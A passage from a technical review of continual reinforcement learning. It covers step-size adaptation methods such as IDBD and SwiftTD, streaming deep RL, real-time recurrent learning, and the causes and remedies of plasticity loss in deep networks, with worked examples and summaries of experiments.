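The brackets with a plus sign turn negative numbers into zero. Line 4 is the ordinary tracking update, and gᵢ is a fading sum of the weight's recent changes. *Adaptation of Cue-Specific Learning Rates in Network Models of Human Category Learning* (Gluck, Glauthier and Sutton, 1992) explains the logic of line 2. A weight's steps are too small if it keeps moving in the same direction, and too large if it overshoots and moves back and forth. Line 2 therefore raises the step size when the latest change agrees with the recent ones and lowers it when they disagree. The constant θ, the meta-step-size, controls how fast the step size changes. Using logarithms keeps every step size positive.

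The rule is an approximate form of gradient descent on the squared error, with gᵢ as the derivative of wᵢ with respect to βᵢ:

1. Raising βᵢ slightly changes the prediction by uᵢgᵢ per unit, so the direction that reduces ½δ² is δuᵢgᵢ. This gives line 2.
2. Differentiating line 4 gives gᵢ + αᵢδuᵢ − αᵢuᵢ²gᵢ, because the error itself falls by uᵢgᵢ per unit. This gives line 5.

Both steps leave out the effect of one weight's step size on the other weights. An exact calculation would need a derivative for every pair of weights, whereas IDBD stores only three numbers per weight.

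This example works through two steps by hand. Both step sizes start at 0.1, and θ is 1, a large value that makes the changes visible. The target is 1 at both steps. The inputs are (1, 1) at the first step and (1, −1) at the second, so the first input equals the target at both steps, while the second equals it only at the first step.

| After step | α₁ | w₁ | g₁ | α₂ | w₂ | g₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
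| 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

At the first step the error is 1, but the step sizes don't change because g is still zero. At the second step the two weights cancel, so the prediction is 0 and the error is again 1. Line 2 adds 1 × 1 × 0.1 to β₁ and 1 × (−1) × 0.1 to β₂, so the first weight's step size rises by about 10% and the second's falls by about 10%.

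### What step-size learning can and cannot do

Adam and RMSProp, two standard optimizers in deep learning, also give each weight its own step size. They divide each step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed et al., 2024) compares them with IDBD on a problem with 20 random inputs. Fifteen of the correct weights are always zero. The other five are +1 or −1, and one of them flips sign every 20 steps. Over 200,000 steps, IDBD performed as well as a learner built to keep those fifteen weights at zero. Adam and RMSProp did slightly worse than plain gradient descent with one step size for all weights. Every input has the same variance and every weight shares the same error, so all the gradients are about equally large. Dividing by their size therefore doesn't separate useful inputs from useless ones.

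In another of their tests, the agent tracks a single drifting number through noise with a variance of 1. If the number moves by about σ per step, the best step size is

α = (−σ² + √(σ⁴ + 4σ²)) / 2.

The best step size is about 0.10 for σ = 0.1, 0.62 for σ = 1 and 0.91 for σ = 3, where σ sets how fast the number being tracked drifts. When Degris and colleagues changed σ every 50,000 steps, IDBD followed the best step size, but RMSProp changed its step size in the wrong direction. Faster drift produces larger errors and therefore larger gradients, and RMSProp responds to larger gradients by taking smaller steps.

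*Analysis of Adam Algorithms for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026) reports more favourable results for Adam, which had the lowest tracking and prediction errors of five standard optimizers on a regression problem with drifting weights. The inputs were correlated and their statistics changed over time, so normalization may have helped more than it does with Degris and colleagues' identical inputs. The comparison did not include IDBD, so it doesn't show whether Adam or IDBD tracks better.

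IDBD also has a serious practical weakness, because the best θ depends on the scale of the problem. When Degris and colleagues repeated the flipping-weights test with correct weights of ±0.1 and ±10, the best θ shifted by five orders of magnitude. Line 2 explains most of this shift. Targets that are 100 times larger make both δ and g 100 times larger, so the same θ changes the step sizes 10,000 times as much. The best step size for plain gradient descent did not shift. A designer who doesn't know the scale in advance therefore still has a setting that is hard to choose, θ instead of the step size. Degris and colleagues regard a practical version for deep networks as an open problem and suggest combining IDBD with normalization.

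Gluck and colleagues tested IDBD as a model of human learning. In an earlier experiment, people sorted words into two categories using four features, of which only two mattered. The experimenter changed the set of words every 80 trials. On the third set, people kept improving, but a standard network with a single step size got worse. The same network with IDBD kept improving because it had already reduced the weights on the irrelevant features to almost zero. Separate step sizes can help even when the correct rule stays the same and only the examples change. But Sutton and colleagues found in 2007 that the gain can be small once there is nothing left to track.

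### SwiftTD

IDBD needs to know the right answer after every prediction. A value estimate has no such answer, because the rewards it predicts arrive later. TD(λ) deals with this by keeping an eligibility trace for each weight, a fading record of how active its input has been:

zᵢ ← γλzᵢ + αᵢuᵢ and wᵢ ← wᵢ + δzᵢ,

where δ is now the temporal-difference error. With γλ = 0.9, an input that was active ten steps ago still receives 35% of the update it would have received at the time. The agent can therefore credit past inputs without storing past observations.

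Kearney, Veeriah and colleagues (2018), in *TIDBD*, extended IDBD to temporal-difference learning. Javed, Sharifnassab and Sutton (2024), in *SwiftTD*, object that TIDBD adjusts its step sizes to reduce the TD(0) error even when the weights learn with a larger λ, so it can fail to raise the step sizes of useful inputs. SwiftTD starts from True Online TD(λ), a version of TD(λ) with corrections that matter when steps are large, and adds three things:

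1. It learns the step sizes with a second trace: pᵢ ← γλpᵢ + uᵢgᵢ and βᵢ ← βᵢ + (θ/αᵢ) δpᵢ. The trace replaces uᵢgᵢ in IDBD, so a later error can still correct an earlier step size.
2. It limits each update. The sum E = Σ αᵢuᵢ² is the fraction of the error that an update removes. If E exceeds a limit η, usually 0.5, the agent multiplies all the step sizes by η/E for that update.
3. Whenever E exceeds η, it also permanently reduces the step sizes of the active inputs, typically by 10%, and resets the records it uses to learn them.

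Suppose 100 inputs are on, each with a step size of 0.05, and the agent predicts 0 when the right answer is 20. Then E is 5, and a full update would raise the prediction to 100. With the limit, each step size is effectively 0.005 and the prediction rises to 10.

Javed and colleagues compared SwiftTD with True Online TD(λ) on more than 50 Atari games. A trained agent played each game, and both algorithms predicted the agent's discounted future reward from 112,916 inputs, nearly all of which indicated the brightness of a pixel. After two hours of play, SwiftTD's average error was no higher than True Online TD(λ)'s in any game, and in some it was ten times lower. In Atlantis and Pooyan, True Online TD(λ) failed at every setting, but SwiftTD learned to anticipate rewards. In Pong, SwiftTD gave the most credit to pixels along the ball's path.

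Removing the learned step sizes worsened the results in all but one game. Removing the limit worsened them in most games, and in Frostbite and Hero it made the weights grow without bound at every setting. The permanent reduction rarely mattered, probably because the step sizes started very small and seldom reached the limit.

However, the comparison doesn't hold memory constant. SwiftTD stores nine numbers per weight and True Online TD(λ) stores three, so True Online TD(λ) could have had three times as many inputs in the same memory. The agent playing the games also never changed its policy. The test therefore shows that SwiftTD learns quickly from a single stream of data, but is weaker evidence of how well it would do over a long life in which the right predictions change. SwiftTD is also sensitive to the size of the rewards. Dividing θ by αᵢ adjusts for the size of the steps, but doubling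 every reward still quadruples the change in βᵢ. In the Atari tests, Javed and colleagues limited rewards to between −1 and 1.

SwiftTD's derivation covers only weighted sums of inputs. To use it with a neural network, Javed and colleagues applied it to the last layer and trained the earlier layer with ordinary TD(λ). This lowered the error in almost all games, but the network had only one layer before the last.

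### From prediction to action

Javed and Sutton (2025), in *Swift-Sarsa*, extend SwiftTD to an agent that chooses its own actions. The agent keeps one set of weights for each action and adds the current inputs only to the traces of the action it takes. Its error is

δ = r + γ v(action just chosen) − v(previous action).

In the test of Swift-Sarsa, the agent receives up to 60,000 on-off signals, but only two matter. One of the two comes on every 50 to 70 steps. If the agent then takes the right one of four actions, it gets a reward four to six steps later. Every other signal comes on at random with a probability that drifts between 1% and 10%, so with 60,000 signals, between 600 and 6,000 meaningless ones are on at any moment. Over 300,000 steps and a wide range of settings, Swift-Sarsa came close to the best possible average reward of about 0.014 per step. It did worse with 60,000 signals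 than with 30,000.

This is promising for a small agent, because it could try out many candidate inputs at once and use the step sizes to pick out the useful ones. But the test is easy in other respects. Random actions are sometimes right, so the agent hardly needs to explore, and a weighted sum of the signals can represent the best policy. Javed and Sutton did not compare Swift-Sarsa with other algorithms, and they say it needs testing on more problems. The number of actions is another obstacle, since an agent with ten on-off motors has 1,024 combinations to choose from and would need a separate set of weights for each.

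### Slow values and fast values

A step size determines how quickly a weight forgets, but an agent may want to remember some things about a situation and forget others. Anand and Precup (2023), in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, split the value estimate into a permanent part P, which changes slowly, and a transient part T, which adapts to the current task:

v̂(x) = P(x) + T(x).

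The long-term and short-term weights in Silver's Go program divide the work in a similar way. *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version with linear features:

1. At every step, update only the weights of T, by temporal-difference learning with the error δ = r + γv̂(x′) − v̂(x). Store x in a buffer.
2. When the task ends, go through the buffer and move P(x) a small fraction of the way towards v̂(x) for each stored x.
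3. Reset T to zero and empty the buffer.

The same error equals (r + γP(x′) − P(x)) + γT(x′) − T(x), so T learns the values of an imaginary task whose reward is the bracketed term, P's prediction error. Anand and Precup prove that if P stays fixed, T converges to the difference between the true values and P. P + T is then correct however inaccurate P is, as long as T can represent the difference. Ordinary temporal-difference learning is a special case of their method in which P is zero and there are no resets, so only T remains.

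The benefit comes after a change of task. Suppose a room is worth 8 to the robot in one task and 4 in another, equally common task. The permanent value settles near 6. When a new task starts, the robot's estimate is off by 2, a squared error of 4. If it had kept the value from the previous task, the squared error would be 0 when the task stays the same and 16 when it switches. If tasks switch with probability q, this averages 16q, so starting again from the permanent value is better only if q is above 1/4, the same probability at which repeating the last target lost its advantage over a fixed prediction. If tasks usually resemble the one before, a complete reset discards useful knowledge.

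The method also requires information about when a task ends, which an agent in a large, continuous world may never get. The buffer takes up more and more memory until the task ends. The division adds little representational power if both parts use the same linear features, because their sum is another weighted sum of those features. The 2026 version lets each part use its own features.

### Learning from each experience once

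Most deep reinforcement learning agents also store past experience. DQN and its successors keep it in a large buffer and train repeatedly on random batches. Storing a million 84-by-84 greyscale pictures takes about 7 gigabytes. Javed and colleagues add that many small updates are slow to affect behaviour, so the agent reacts late to recent events.

A streaming agent learns from each observation as it arrives and then discards it. Early algorithms such as temporal-difference learning and Sarsa worked this way. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood (2024) tested whether modern algorithms could too. They reduced the replay buffer to a single transition and made the agent update immediately. On Atari games and simulated robots, several kinds of algorithms failed to learn stably, even after tuning. Elsayed and colleagues call this failure the "stream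 barrier".

The temporal coherence that helps a tracker can also cause a network to lose what it learned earlier. A robot that spends an hour in the kitchen makes thousands of similar updates in a row. Because all rooms share the network's weights, these updates can make its value estimates for the bedroom less accurate. A random batch contains data from both rooms, so their effects on the weights partly balance.

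Another cause is overshooting, which depends on the scale of the inputs as well as the step size. Suppose the estimate is a single weight times a pixel's brightness of 200, and the step size is 0.001. One update changes the prediction by 0.001 × 200² = 40 times the error, so an error of 1 becomes −39, then 1,521. If the agent first divides the brightness by 255, the same step size removes only about 0.06% of the error per update. Averaging over a batch hides some of these extremes, but a streaming agent has to handle each observation separately.

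Elsayed and colleagues responded with a family of algorithms called StreamX. According to *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these learn reliably with one shared group of settings, and without a buffer, batches or the delayed copy of the network that DQN uses for its targets. Some of them use eligibility traces. For a network's value estimate v̂, the basic rule is

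z ← γλz + ∇v̂(x) and w ← w + αδz,

where ∇v̂(x) lists how sensitive the estimate is to each weight. This takes two numbers per weight, and the cost per step is proportional to the number of weights. Rescaling the observations and the outputs of each layer to a standard range helps greatly, as *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

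*Intentional Updates* takes a more direct approach to overshooting. It selects step sizes by how much they should change the network's output, not its weights. The idea resembles normalized LMS, an old rule for linear prediction that sets

α = η / Σ uᵢ²,

so that every update removes a fraction η of the error. With η = 0.1, the prediction from the pixel moves a tenth of the way to the target whether or not the agent has rescaled the brightness. In a deep network the calculation is only approximate, since sensitivities change as the weights move. A learner that predicts values also has no final target to aim at. And unlike IDBD, normalized LMS gives useful and useless inputs the same step size, so it makes learning stable without deciding what the agent should learn about.

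Evidence from physical robots is still limited. The 2026 analysis reports that Vasan and colleagues used streaming to train a robot arm to reach for targets and a Roomba to navigate, both from scratch. Walking on four legs and handling objects are harder to learn this way. The analysis also says that nobody had previously studied whether streaming helps robots adapt and keep learning, although that is the main reason a small agent would need streaming. Reusing stored experience reduces the need for physical trials, which are slow and expensive, so a robot with spare memory may do better with a buffer. Stable updates also don't guarantee that a network stays able to learn, which is a separate problem that continual backpropagation was designed to address.

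### Learning what to remember

All these methods adjust what an agent does with its inputs, so none of them can recover the colour shown at the start of the T-maze if the agent state has already lost it. An agent with a recurrent network can learn what to keep by adjusting the weights in its update rule f, but it must then determine how a weight's effect many steps ago contributed to the current error.

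The usual method is truncated backpropagation through time. The agent stores the last T steps and works backwards through them. Take a memory with one unit, which updates as

x′ = wx + vo.

The input o is 1 for blue and −1 for red at the start of the corridor, and 0 afterwards. With w = 0.9, the unit still holds 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 of the original signal 20 steps later, so the error at the junction should affect v, the weight that lets the colour into memory. If T is 10, however, every input in the stored stretch is 0, and the method calculates that v had no effect. The agent therefore gets no signal to store the colour more strongly.

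Real-time recurrent learning avoids this by working forwards. At each step the agent updates the sensitivity of its memory to each weight. For the single unit, these are

J_v′ = wJ_v + o and J_w′ = wJ_w + x.

On a blue run, J_v starts at 1 when the colour appears and falls by 10% per step, so it is 0.12 at the junction, which is exactly right. The agent needs only two extra numbers, however long the corridor is.

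The amount of computation grows sharply when units are connected to each other, because every weight can then affect every unit. A layer of 512 units has 262,144 recurrent weights, so it needs 512 × 262,144, or about 134 million, sensitivities. Updating them takes about 69 billion multiplications per step.

Javed, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Real-Time Recurrent Learning Using Columnar-Constructive Networks*, restrict the connections instead of approximating the gradient. In a columnar network, each unit depends only on the current input and its own previous value. A weight then affects only one unit, so the agent needs one sensitivity per weight, and the cost grows in proportion to the number of weights. For 512 simple units with ten inputs each, the methods compare as follows:

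| Method | Numbers carried between steps for learning | Longest dependency the gradient covers |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated backpropagation, T = 10 | 5,120 past unit values, plus past inputs | 10 steps |
| Exact gradient, all units connected | About 134 million, for the recurrent weights alone | No limit |
| Exact gradient, columnar | 5,632 | No limit |

Even with no limit, the agent may be unable to learn some dependencies. With w = 0.9, the sensitivity after 100 steps is below 0.00003, so the exact gradient is almost zero. The sensitivities are also exact only while the weights stay fixed, so in an agent that keeps learning they are slightly out of date.

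The drawback of this restriction is that no unit can build on what another has computed. A constructive network overcomes this by learning one feature at a time and using earlier features as inputs to later ones, but it cannot learn several features in parallel. Javed, Shah and colleagues combine the two designs in a columnar-constructive network, which learns a group of independent units together and then adds another group on top. Javed and colleagues think combining SwiftTD with recursive gradient methods of this kind is a promising way to build an agent state without stored data.

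This design conflicts somewhat with continual learning. For the gradient to stay exact and easy to compute, a finished group must stop changing while later groups learn from it. Otherwise, a weight in the first group would affect every unit above it, and the agent would need sensitivities for all of those units too. If the world changes so that an early feature is no longer useful, the agent can add new features only while it has memory left.

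## Why deep networks lose the ability to keep adapting

Algorithms for endless learning rely on updates still working after millions of earlier ones. In deep networks they often don't, because standard training gradually reduces the network's plasticity, its ability to keep adapting.

A network has lost plasticity if it learns from new data more slowly or less accurately than a new network of the same size would. Catastrophic forgetting is a different problem, in which new training ruins old knowledge, as when a robot's updates in the kitchen spoil its estimates for the bedroom. Forgetting a room does little harm to a tracker that can relearn the room on its next visit, but relearning requires a network that has kept its plasticity.

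### What happens in long experiments

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. It trained on 1,200 pictures, going through them 250 times, and then classified 200 new ones. The pairs were random, so later tasks were no harder than early ones. With standard training, deep networks classified up to 88% of test pictures correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they were only slightly better than a linear network, or worse, depending on the step size. The linear network had an advantage because the experimenters reset the output layer before every task. A linear network has no other layer, so it always started afresh. But the deep networks also did much worse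 than they had on early tasks.

The next experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. An 18-layer network started with five classes and received five more at a time, while still training on the old ones. Its accuracy would fall anyway as classes were added, so Dohare and colleagues compared it with a network retrained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training improved the network's accuracy at first but lowered it after 40 classes, and with all 100 classes the network was 5% less accurate than the retrained one.

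They also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk using PPO, which had failed on the swimming robot that was never reset. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. With constant friction, its reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Researchers usually end such experiments after 3 million steps, so they would not see the collapse. The collapse involves both problems, because the agent forgot a good way of walking and then could not relearn it.

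*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar decline in Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. The agent cycled through five Atari games, playing each for 20 million frames at a time. In most games it learned more slowly on each return and reached a lower score. The evidence comes from only five runs, because some experiments took 50 days. The decline depended on how much the tasks differed. When the agent cycled through variants of a single game, it lost plasticity in Breakout but improved in Freeway.

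### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues' remedy is to keep replacing the least useful units of the network with new random ones. At every step, continual backpropagation does the following:

1. Update all the weights by gradient descent, as usual.
2. Add 1 to the age of every hidden unit and update its utility:

   utility ← 0.99 × utility + 0.01 × |output| × Σ |outgoing weights|.

3. In each layer, multiply the number of units older than a set age by the replacement rate, and add the result to the layer's counter.
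4. If the counter exceeds 1, pick the unit with the lowest utility among those old enough. Give it new random incoming weights, set its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero, and subtract 1 from the counter.

A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3. A unit that always outputs zero contributes nothing, so the algorithm soon replaces it. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the last layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was 10⁻⁵, so the algorithm replaced about one unit in that layer every 200 updates.

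A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so adding it does not change the network's predictions. The zero weights also give the unit a utility of zero, so it would be replaced next if there were no minimum age for replacement. That minimum was 1,000 updates in the CIFAR-100 experiment, which gave the unit time to develop useful outgoing weights.

Continual backpropagation performed best in the ImageNet experiment and eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, a network trained with it reached its best accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, compared with 125 for a new network, so it had kept something useful from earlier tasks. When used to control the ant with constant friction, the method kept improving performance for all 50 million steps. The researchers combined it with a slight penalty on large weights in that experiment, because the results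 otherwise depended heavily on the settings.

Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of utility is a rule of thumb. A unit that always outputs 1 can score highly, even though a constant could replace it. The measure is also based only on current data. If a unit that recognises the kitchen outputs zero in the bedroom, its utility falls below 1% of its former value in about 460 updates, and the algorithm may then replace it. Continual backpropagation therefore does not prevent forgetting, although it keeps a network able to learn.

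### Proposed causes

**Inactive units.** If a ReLU unit outputs zero for every input, its incoming weights receive no gradient and stop changing. In the value-estimating layers that Abbas and colleagues studied, fewer than 1% of units were eventually producing nonzero outputs. By the tenth visit to the game Alien, the weights were changing only 20% as much as on the first, even though the error was large.

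Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) observed how units become inactive in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*. When the correct answers suddenly change, the network must first become less confident in its old ones. During this phase, updates tend to push a unit's weighted sum in the same direction for all inputs, which switches many units off. Other units end up with a positive sum for every input. These still pass on gradients but act like linear units, so the network loses some of its ability to represent nonlinear functions.

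Weights tend to grow during long training, so an update of a given size changes them proportionally less. The effect is stronger with layer normalization, which rescales the signals in a layer to a standard mean and spread. Doubling all the weights that feed a normalized layer leaves its output unchanged but halves the gradient, so the relative change in the weights under ordinary gradient descent is only a quarter as large.

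**Loss of rank.** Units can also become copies of each other, which lowers the layer's effective rank, a measure of how many independent signals its units carry. With two signals, the effective rank is 2 if they are equally strong, but about 1.06 if one accounts for 99% of the total strength.

**Curvature.** Suppose the error has a curvature of 100 in one direction of the weights and 1 in another. With a step size of 0.01, which suits the steep direction, gradient descent takes 69 updates to halve the distance to the best weights in the flat direction. If the steep curvature rises to 1,000, the step size must fall to about 0.001, and halving that distance takes 693 updates. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, found that gradient descent on changing targets increased the curvature of the steepest directions much faster than random weight changes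 of the same size did. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) instead attributes the problem to directions losing their curvature. Either change can widen the gap between steep and flat directions.

**Targets.** The values a network has to predict rise as the policy improves. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for naming a picture correctly and then sees another random picture. With γ = 0.99, and if the agent names every later picture correctly, the right answer is worth 100 and a wrong one 99. Nearly all of the target is a constant that does not affect which answer is best. Lyle and colleagues (2024) trained networks on fixed random targets with different constants added. The larger the constant, the worse the networks learned new targets later.

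**The optimizer.** Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. By default, the first average reacts about 100 times faster than the second. If the gradient has long been 0.01 and jumps to 1, the updates grow to about 6.5 times their usual size within ten steps. If both averages react equally fast, the ratio never exceeds 1. Making them equally fast helped PPO do much better on the ant with changing friction, but its performance still declined.

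### Evidence that separates the causes

Lyle and colleagues (2023) trained 128 DQN agents on simple image tasks and regularly measured their networks' plasticity by testing how well copies could learn random new targets. They looked at the size of the weights, the rank of the weights, the rank of the units' outputs and the number of inactive units. Each quantity correlated positively with plasticity in some tasks and negatively in others. This is good evidence that none of them is a universal cause of plasticity loss, but each could still reduce plasticity in particular networks. For example, large weights can slow learning, but weights stop growing once most units are inactive, so the least plastic networks may still have small weights.

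Larger models show similar exceptions. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 to 314 million weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The models trained on eight languages in turn, and after each cycle the researchers measured how quickly a copy learned Vietnamese. Their results and earlier ones rule out simple versions of several explanations:

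| Proposed cause | Result that it does not explain | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive units | The model with 12 million weights kept losing plasticity while its share of inactive units did not rise | Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues |
| Growing weights | The model with 106 million weights began to lose plasticity while its average weight shrank | Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues |
| Loss of rank | Shrinking all weights and adding noise nearly eliminated the loss, although the rank was lower than with standard training | Dohare and colleagues |
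| Changing targets | Fixed targets with a large constant also made later learning worse | Lyle and colleagues |

Abbas and colleagues tested whether inactive units cause the loss by changing the units themselves, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. They replaced each ReLU unit with a pair, one for the weighted sum and one for its negative, so that one of the two is always active unless the sum is exactly zero. The agent then matched or exceeded its earlier performance on later visits to all five games, so inactive units were probably a major cause of the loss in that experiment. The agent still forgot each game between visits and had to relearn it.

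Networks lose more plasticity when their data changes suddenly. When Lyle and colleagues replaced 1% of a dataset's labels at a time, the network learned almost as well as before, but replacing more labels at once caused steep declines, even though the total number replaced was the same. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) also reports less plasticity loss when tasks change gradually. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' three smallest models lost plasticity even on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so sudden change isn't necessary. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause of plasticity loss as still unknown.

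### Why linear networks appear to be spared

A network with a single linear layer and squared error usually has one best setting of its weights, and every update moves towards it. If each update removes 1% of the remaining distance, 500 updates remove more than 99% of the original distance, wherever the previous task left the weights. Lewandowski, Schuurmans and Machado (2024) use this in *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* to prove that such a network can learn any sequence of tasks, provided that each lasts long enough and the best weights stay within a fixed range.

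Deep linear networks are harder to analyse because each layer's gradient depends on the weights of the others. In the smallest example, the output is w₂w₁x, and the gradient for w₁ is proportional to w₂. Learning stops completely only if both weights reach zero, whereas a ReLU unit stops learning whenever its weighted sum is negative for all inputs. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that networks of many separate chains like this one keep learning if they meet the conditions for learning a single task.

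For general deep linear networks, the evidence is experimental. Networks with up to 16 layers had to memorize random labels for handwritten digits, and the labels changed every 100 passes through the data. ReLU networks were much more accurate on the first few tasks, but at every depth their accuracy eventually fell below that of the linear networks. This agrees with the collapse of ReLU policies in the interactivity test. But the researchers chose digits that a linear network could separate perfectly. On most problems, a linear network would keep its plasticity but still perform poorly because it cannot represent a good solution.

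They therefore propose a compromise in which each weighted sum feeds both a sine and a cosine unit. At any point, at least one of the two is close to linear, yet the network can still represent curves. The network kept learning in several image-classification tests, but none of the tests involved reinforcement learning.

### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to reset all or part of the network to new random weights from time to time. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares resets with layer normalization on simulated robots with noisy observations or actions. Both improved final performance on the two harder tasks but not on the easiest. Resets alone beat resets combined with layer normalization at every level of observation noise, but the combination did better with noisy actions.

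A reset agent normally relearns from a large buffer of stored experience. Dohare and colleagues point out that without one, the agent has to start over, so full resets are a poor fit for agents with little memory. Resetting individual units avoids this, but the choice of units matters. In a preliminary comparison on the ant task, ReDo, which resets units with low activity, did worse than only penalizing large weights. In *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing connections during training generally worked about as well as ReDo or resetting layers, but the differences were often too small to rank the methods.

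**Regularization.** L2 regularization pulls every weight towards zero. L2 Init, which *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) proposes, pulls it towards its initial value instead. As *FIRE* (2026) sets out, the methods add these penalties to the error:

L2: λ Σ w², and L2 Init: λ Σ (w − w₀)²,

where w₀ is the initial weight and λ the strength of the pull. If a unit is no longer useful, L2 shrinks its weights until it does almost nothing, while L2 Init gradually turns it back into a fresh random unit. L2 Init therefore resembles a slow form of continual backpropagation. It also requires the agent to store its initial weights or be able to generate them again.

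The pull can also prevent good solutions. On the ant, L2 regularization avoided the collapse only when it was so strong that the agent got stuck with a mediocre way of walking. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) notes that shrinking weights can work adequately with layer normalization, but that this needs careful tuning.

The results for normalization conflict. Lyle and colleagues found that layer normalization improved DQN's overall performance across 57 Atari games. In their later paper, combining it with L2 regularization kept networks from losing the ability to adapt in all their image-classification tests, but L2 interfered with learning on Atari. Dohare and colleagues found that a different kind, online normalization, helped at first on Permuted MNIST, the test with rearranged pixels, but then led to a sharper decline than standard training.

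*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) gives a reason why normalization may not help if it is added too late. Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical. Normalization cannot separate them because it treats both the same way, but random replacement can. In one of the paper's experiments, switching from standard training to continual backpropagation raised the rank again and lowered the error.

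None of these remedies has worked across all the tasks in these studies, and the evidence from large models is thin. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' models already used layer normalization and shrinking weights, and all of them eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The number of language blocks before the decline, each 5 billion tokens long, grew roughly as

1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × (number of weights)^0.83.

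Doubling the size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts that a model with a billion weights will decline after about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, but this extrapolates from models less than a third as large. The measure also makes plasticity loss easier to find, because it compares each model with itself after the first cycle. A model can decline on this measure and still learn Vietnamese faster than an untrained one.

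The researchers did not test resets or continual backpropagation on these models. They mention a method that others had tried on models with more than a billion weights, but over only eight tasks, which may be too few for the loss of adaptability to appear.

### Poor training or too few weights

A network that has lost plasticity does badly even on tasks it has enough weights to learn. The ImageNet networks had already reached high accuracy on equally difficult tasks. Abbas and colleagues' paired units also preserved plasticity in a version with about half as many weights in most layers. When Lyle and colleagues' networks learned new targets late in training, their error fell more slowly instead of levelling off early. These results indicate a failure of optimization and don't show that the networks were too small for their environment.

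Another of Dohare and colleagues' experiments involves both problems. A network with five hidden units had to imitate a fixed network with 100 while some of the inputs changed slowly. The small network could not represent the whole target, so it had to track the part that mattered at the moment. The researchers tried different step sizes and six types of unit, and in every case the network did well at first but its error later rose. The network had five hidden units throughout, so the shortage of units can explain why some error always remained but not why the error grew.

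Conversely, a network can keep its plasticity and still be too small. The straight line the robot fits to the three rooms can keep adapting forever, but it will never fit all three at once, even with continual backpropagation.

Larger networks can represent more and also lose less plasticity. On Permuted MNIST, networks with 100 units per layer lost the most plasticity and those with 10,000 lost less. If a larger agent does better late in a long experiment, the reason may be either its greater capacity or its better-preserved ability to learn. To tell these apart, an experimenter can train a new network of the original size on the agent's current data. If the new network does better, the old one had lost plasticity. The same check is necessary when a frozen agent outperforms one that keeps learning, because the learning agent may have done worse only because it lost plasticity, in an environment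 where an agent that could still adapt would have outperformed the frozen one.

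## Experiments on frozen, adapting and larger agents

A learning agent may beat a frozen one because neither has enough weights to represent the whole environment, but it may also have had newer data, more memory or better tuning. An experiment can separate these causes by keeping the environment's rules fixed and varying the agents' capacity. At each capacity, one agent stops learning after training and another keeps learning. If the environment is too big for every agent in the range, the agent that keeps learning should hold its lead as both grow. If the problem has a simple solution, the frozen agent should catch up at some practical size.

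### What a fair test requires

The house with 1,000 unrelated rooms and 100 steps in each is an example of what such results could look like. Suppose both agents can tell the rooms apart and store C values. The frozen agent stores the values of C rooms and is wrong in all the others. The learning agent permanently stores the values of C − 1 rooms and uses its remaining slot for the value it saw most recently, so in any other room it is wrong only on the first step.

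| Values stored | Frozen agent is wrong | Learning agent is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% of the time | 1% of the time |
| 500 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 900 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.001% |

The frozen agent catches up only when it can store the whole house. An experiment at a single size gives one row of this table, and even a large gap in that row might close if the agents had twice the memory.

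Limited capacity also has to be the cause of the gap between frozen and learning agents. A frozen agent can fail because its training data left something out, which more data would fix, or because it has no memory other than its weights, as in the Black and White problem. A learning agent can fail because it has lost plasticity. Learning also takes computing time. By a common rule of thumb, computing an update to a neural network takes about twice as many calculations as making the prediction, so a frozen agent using the same amount of computation could have roughly three times as many weights.

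### Frozen and adapting agents of one size

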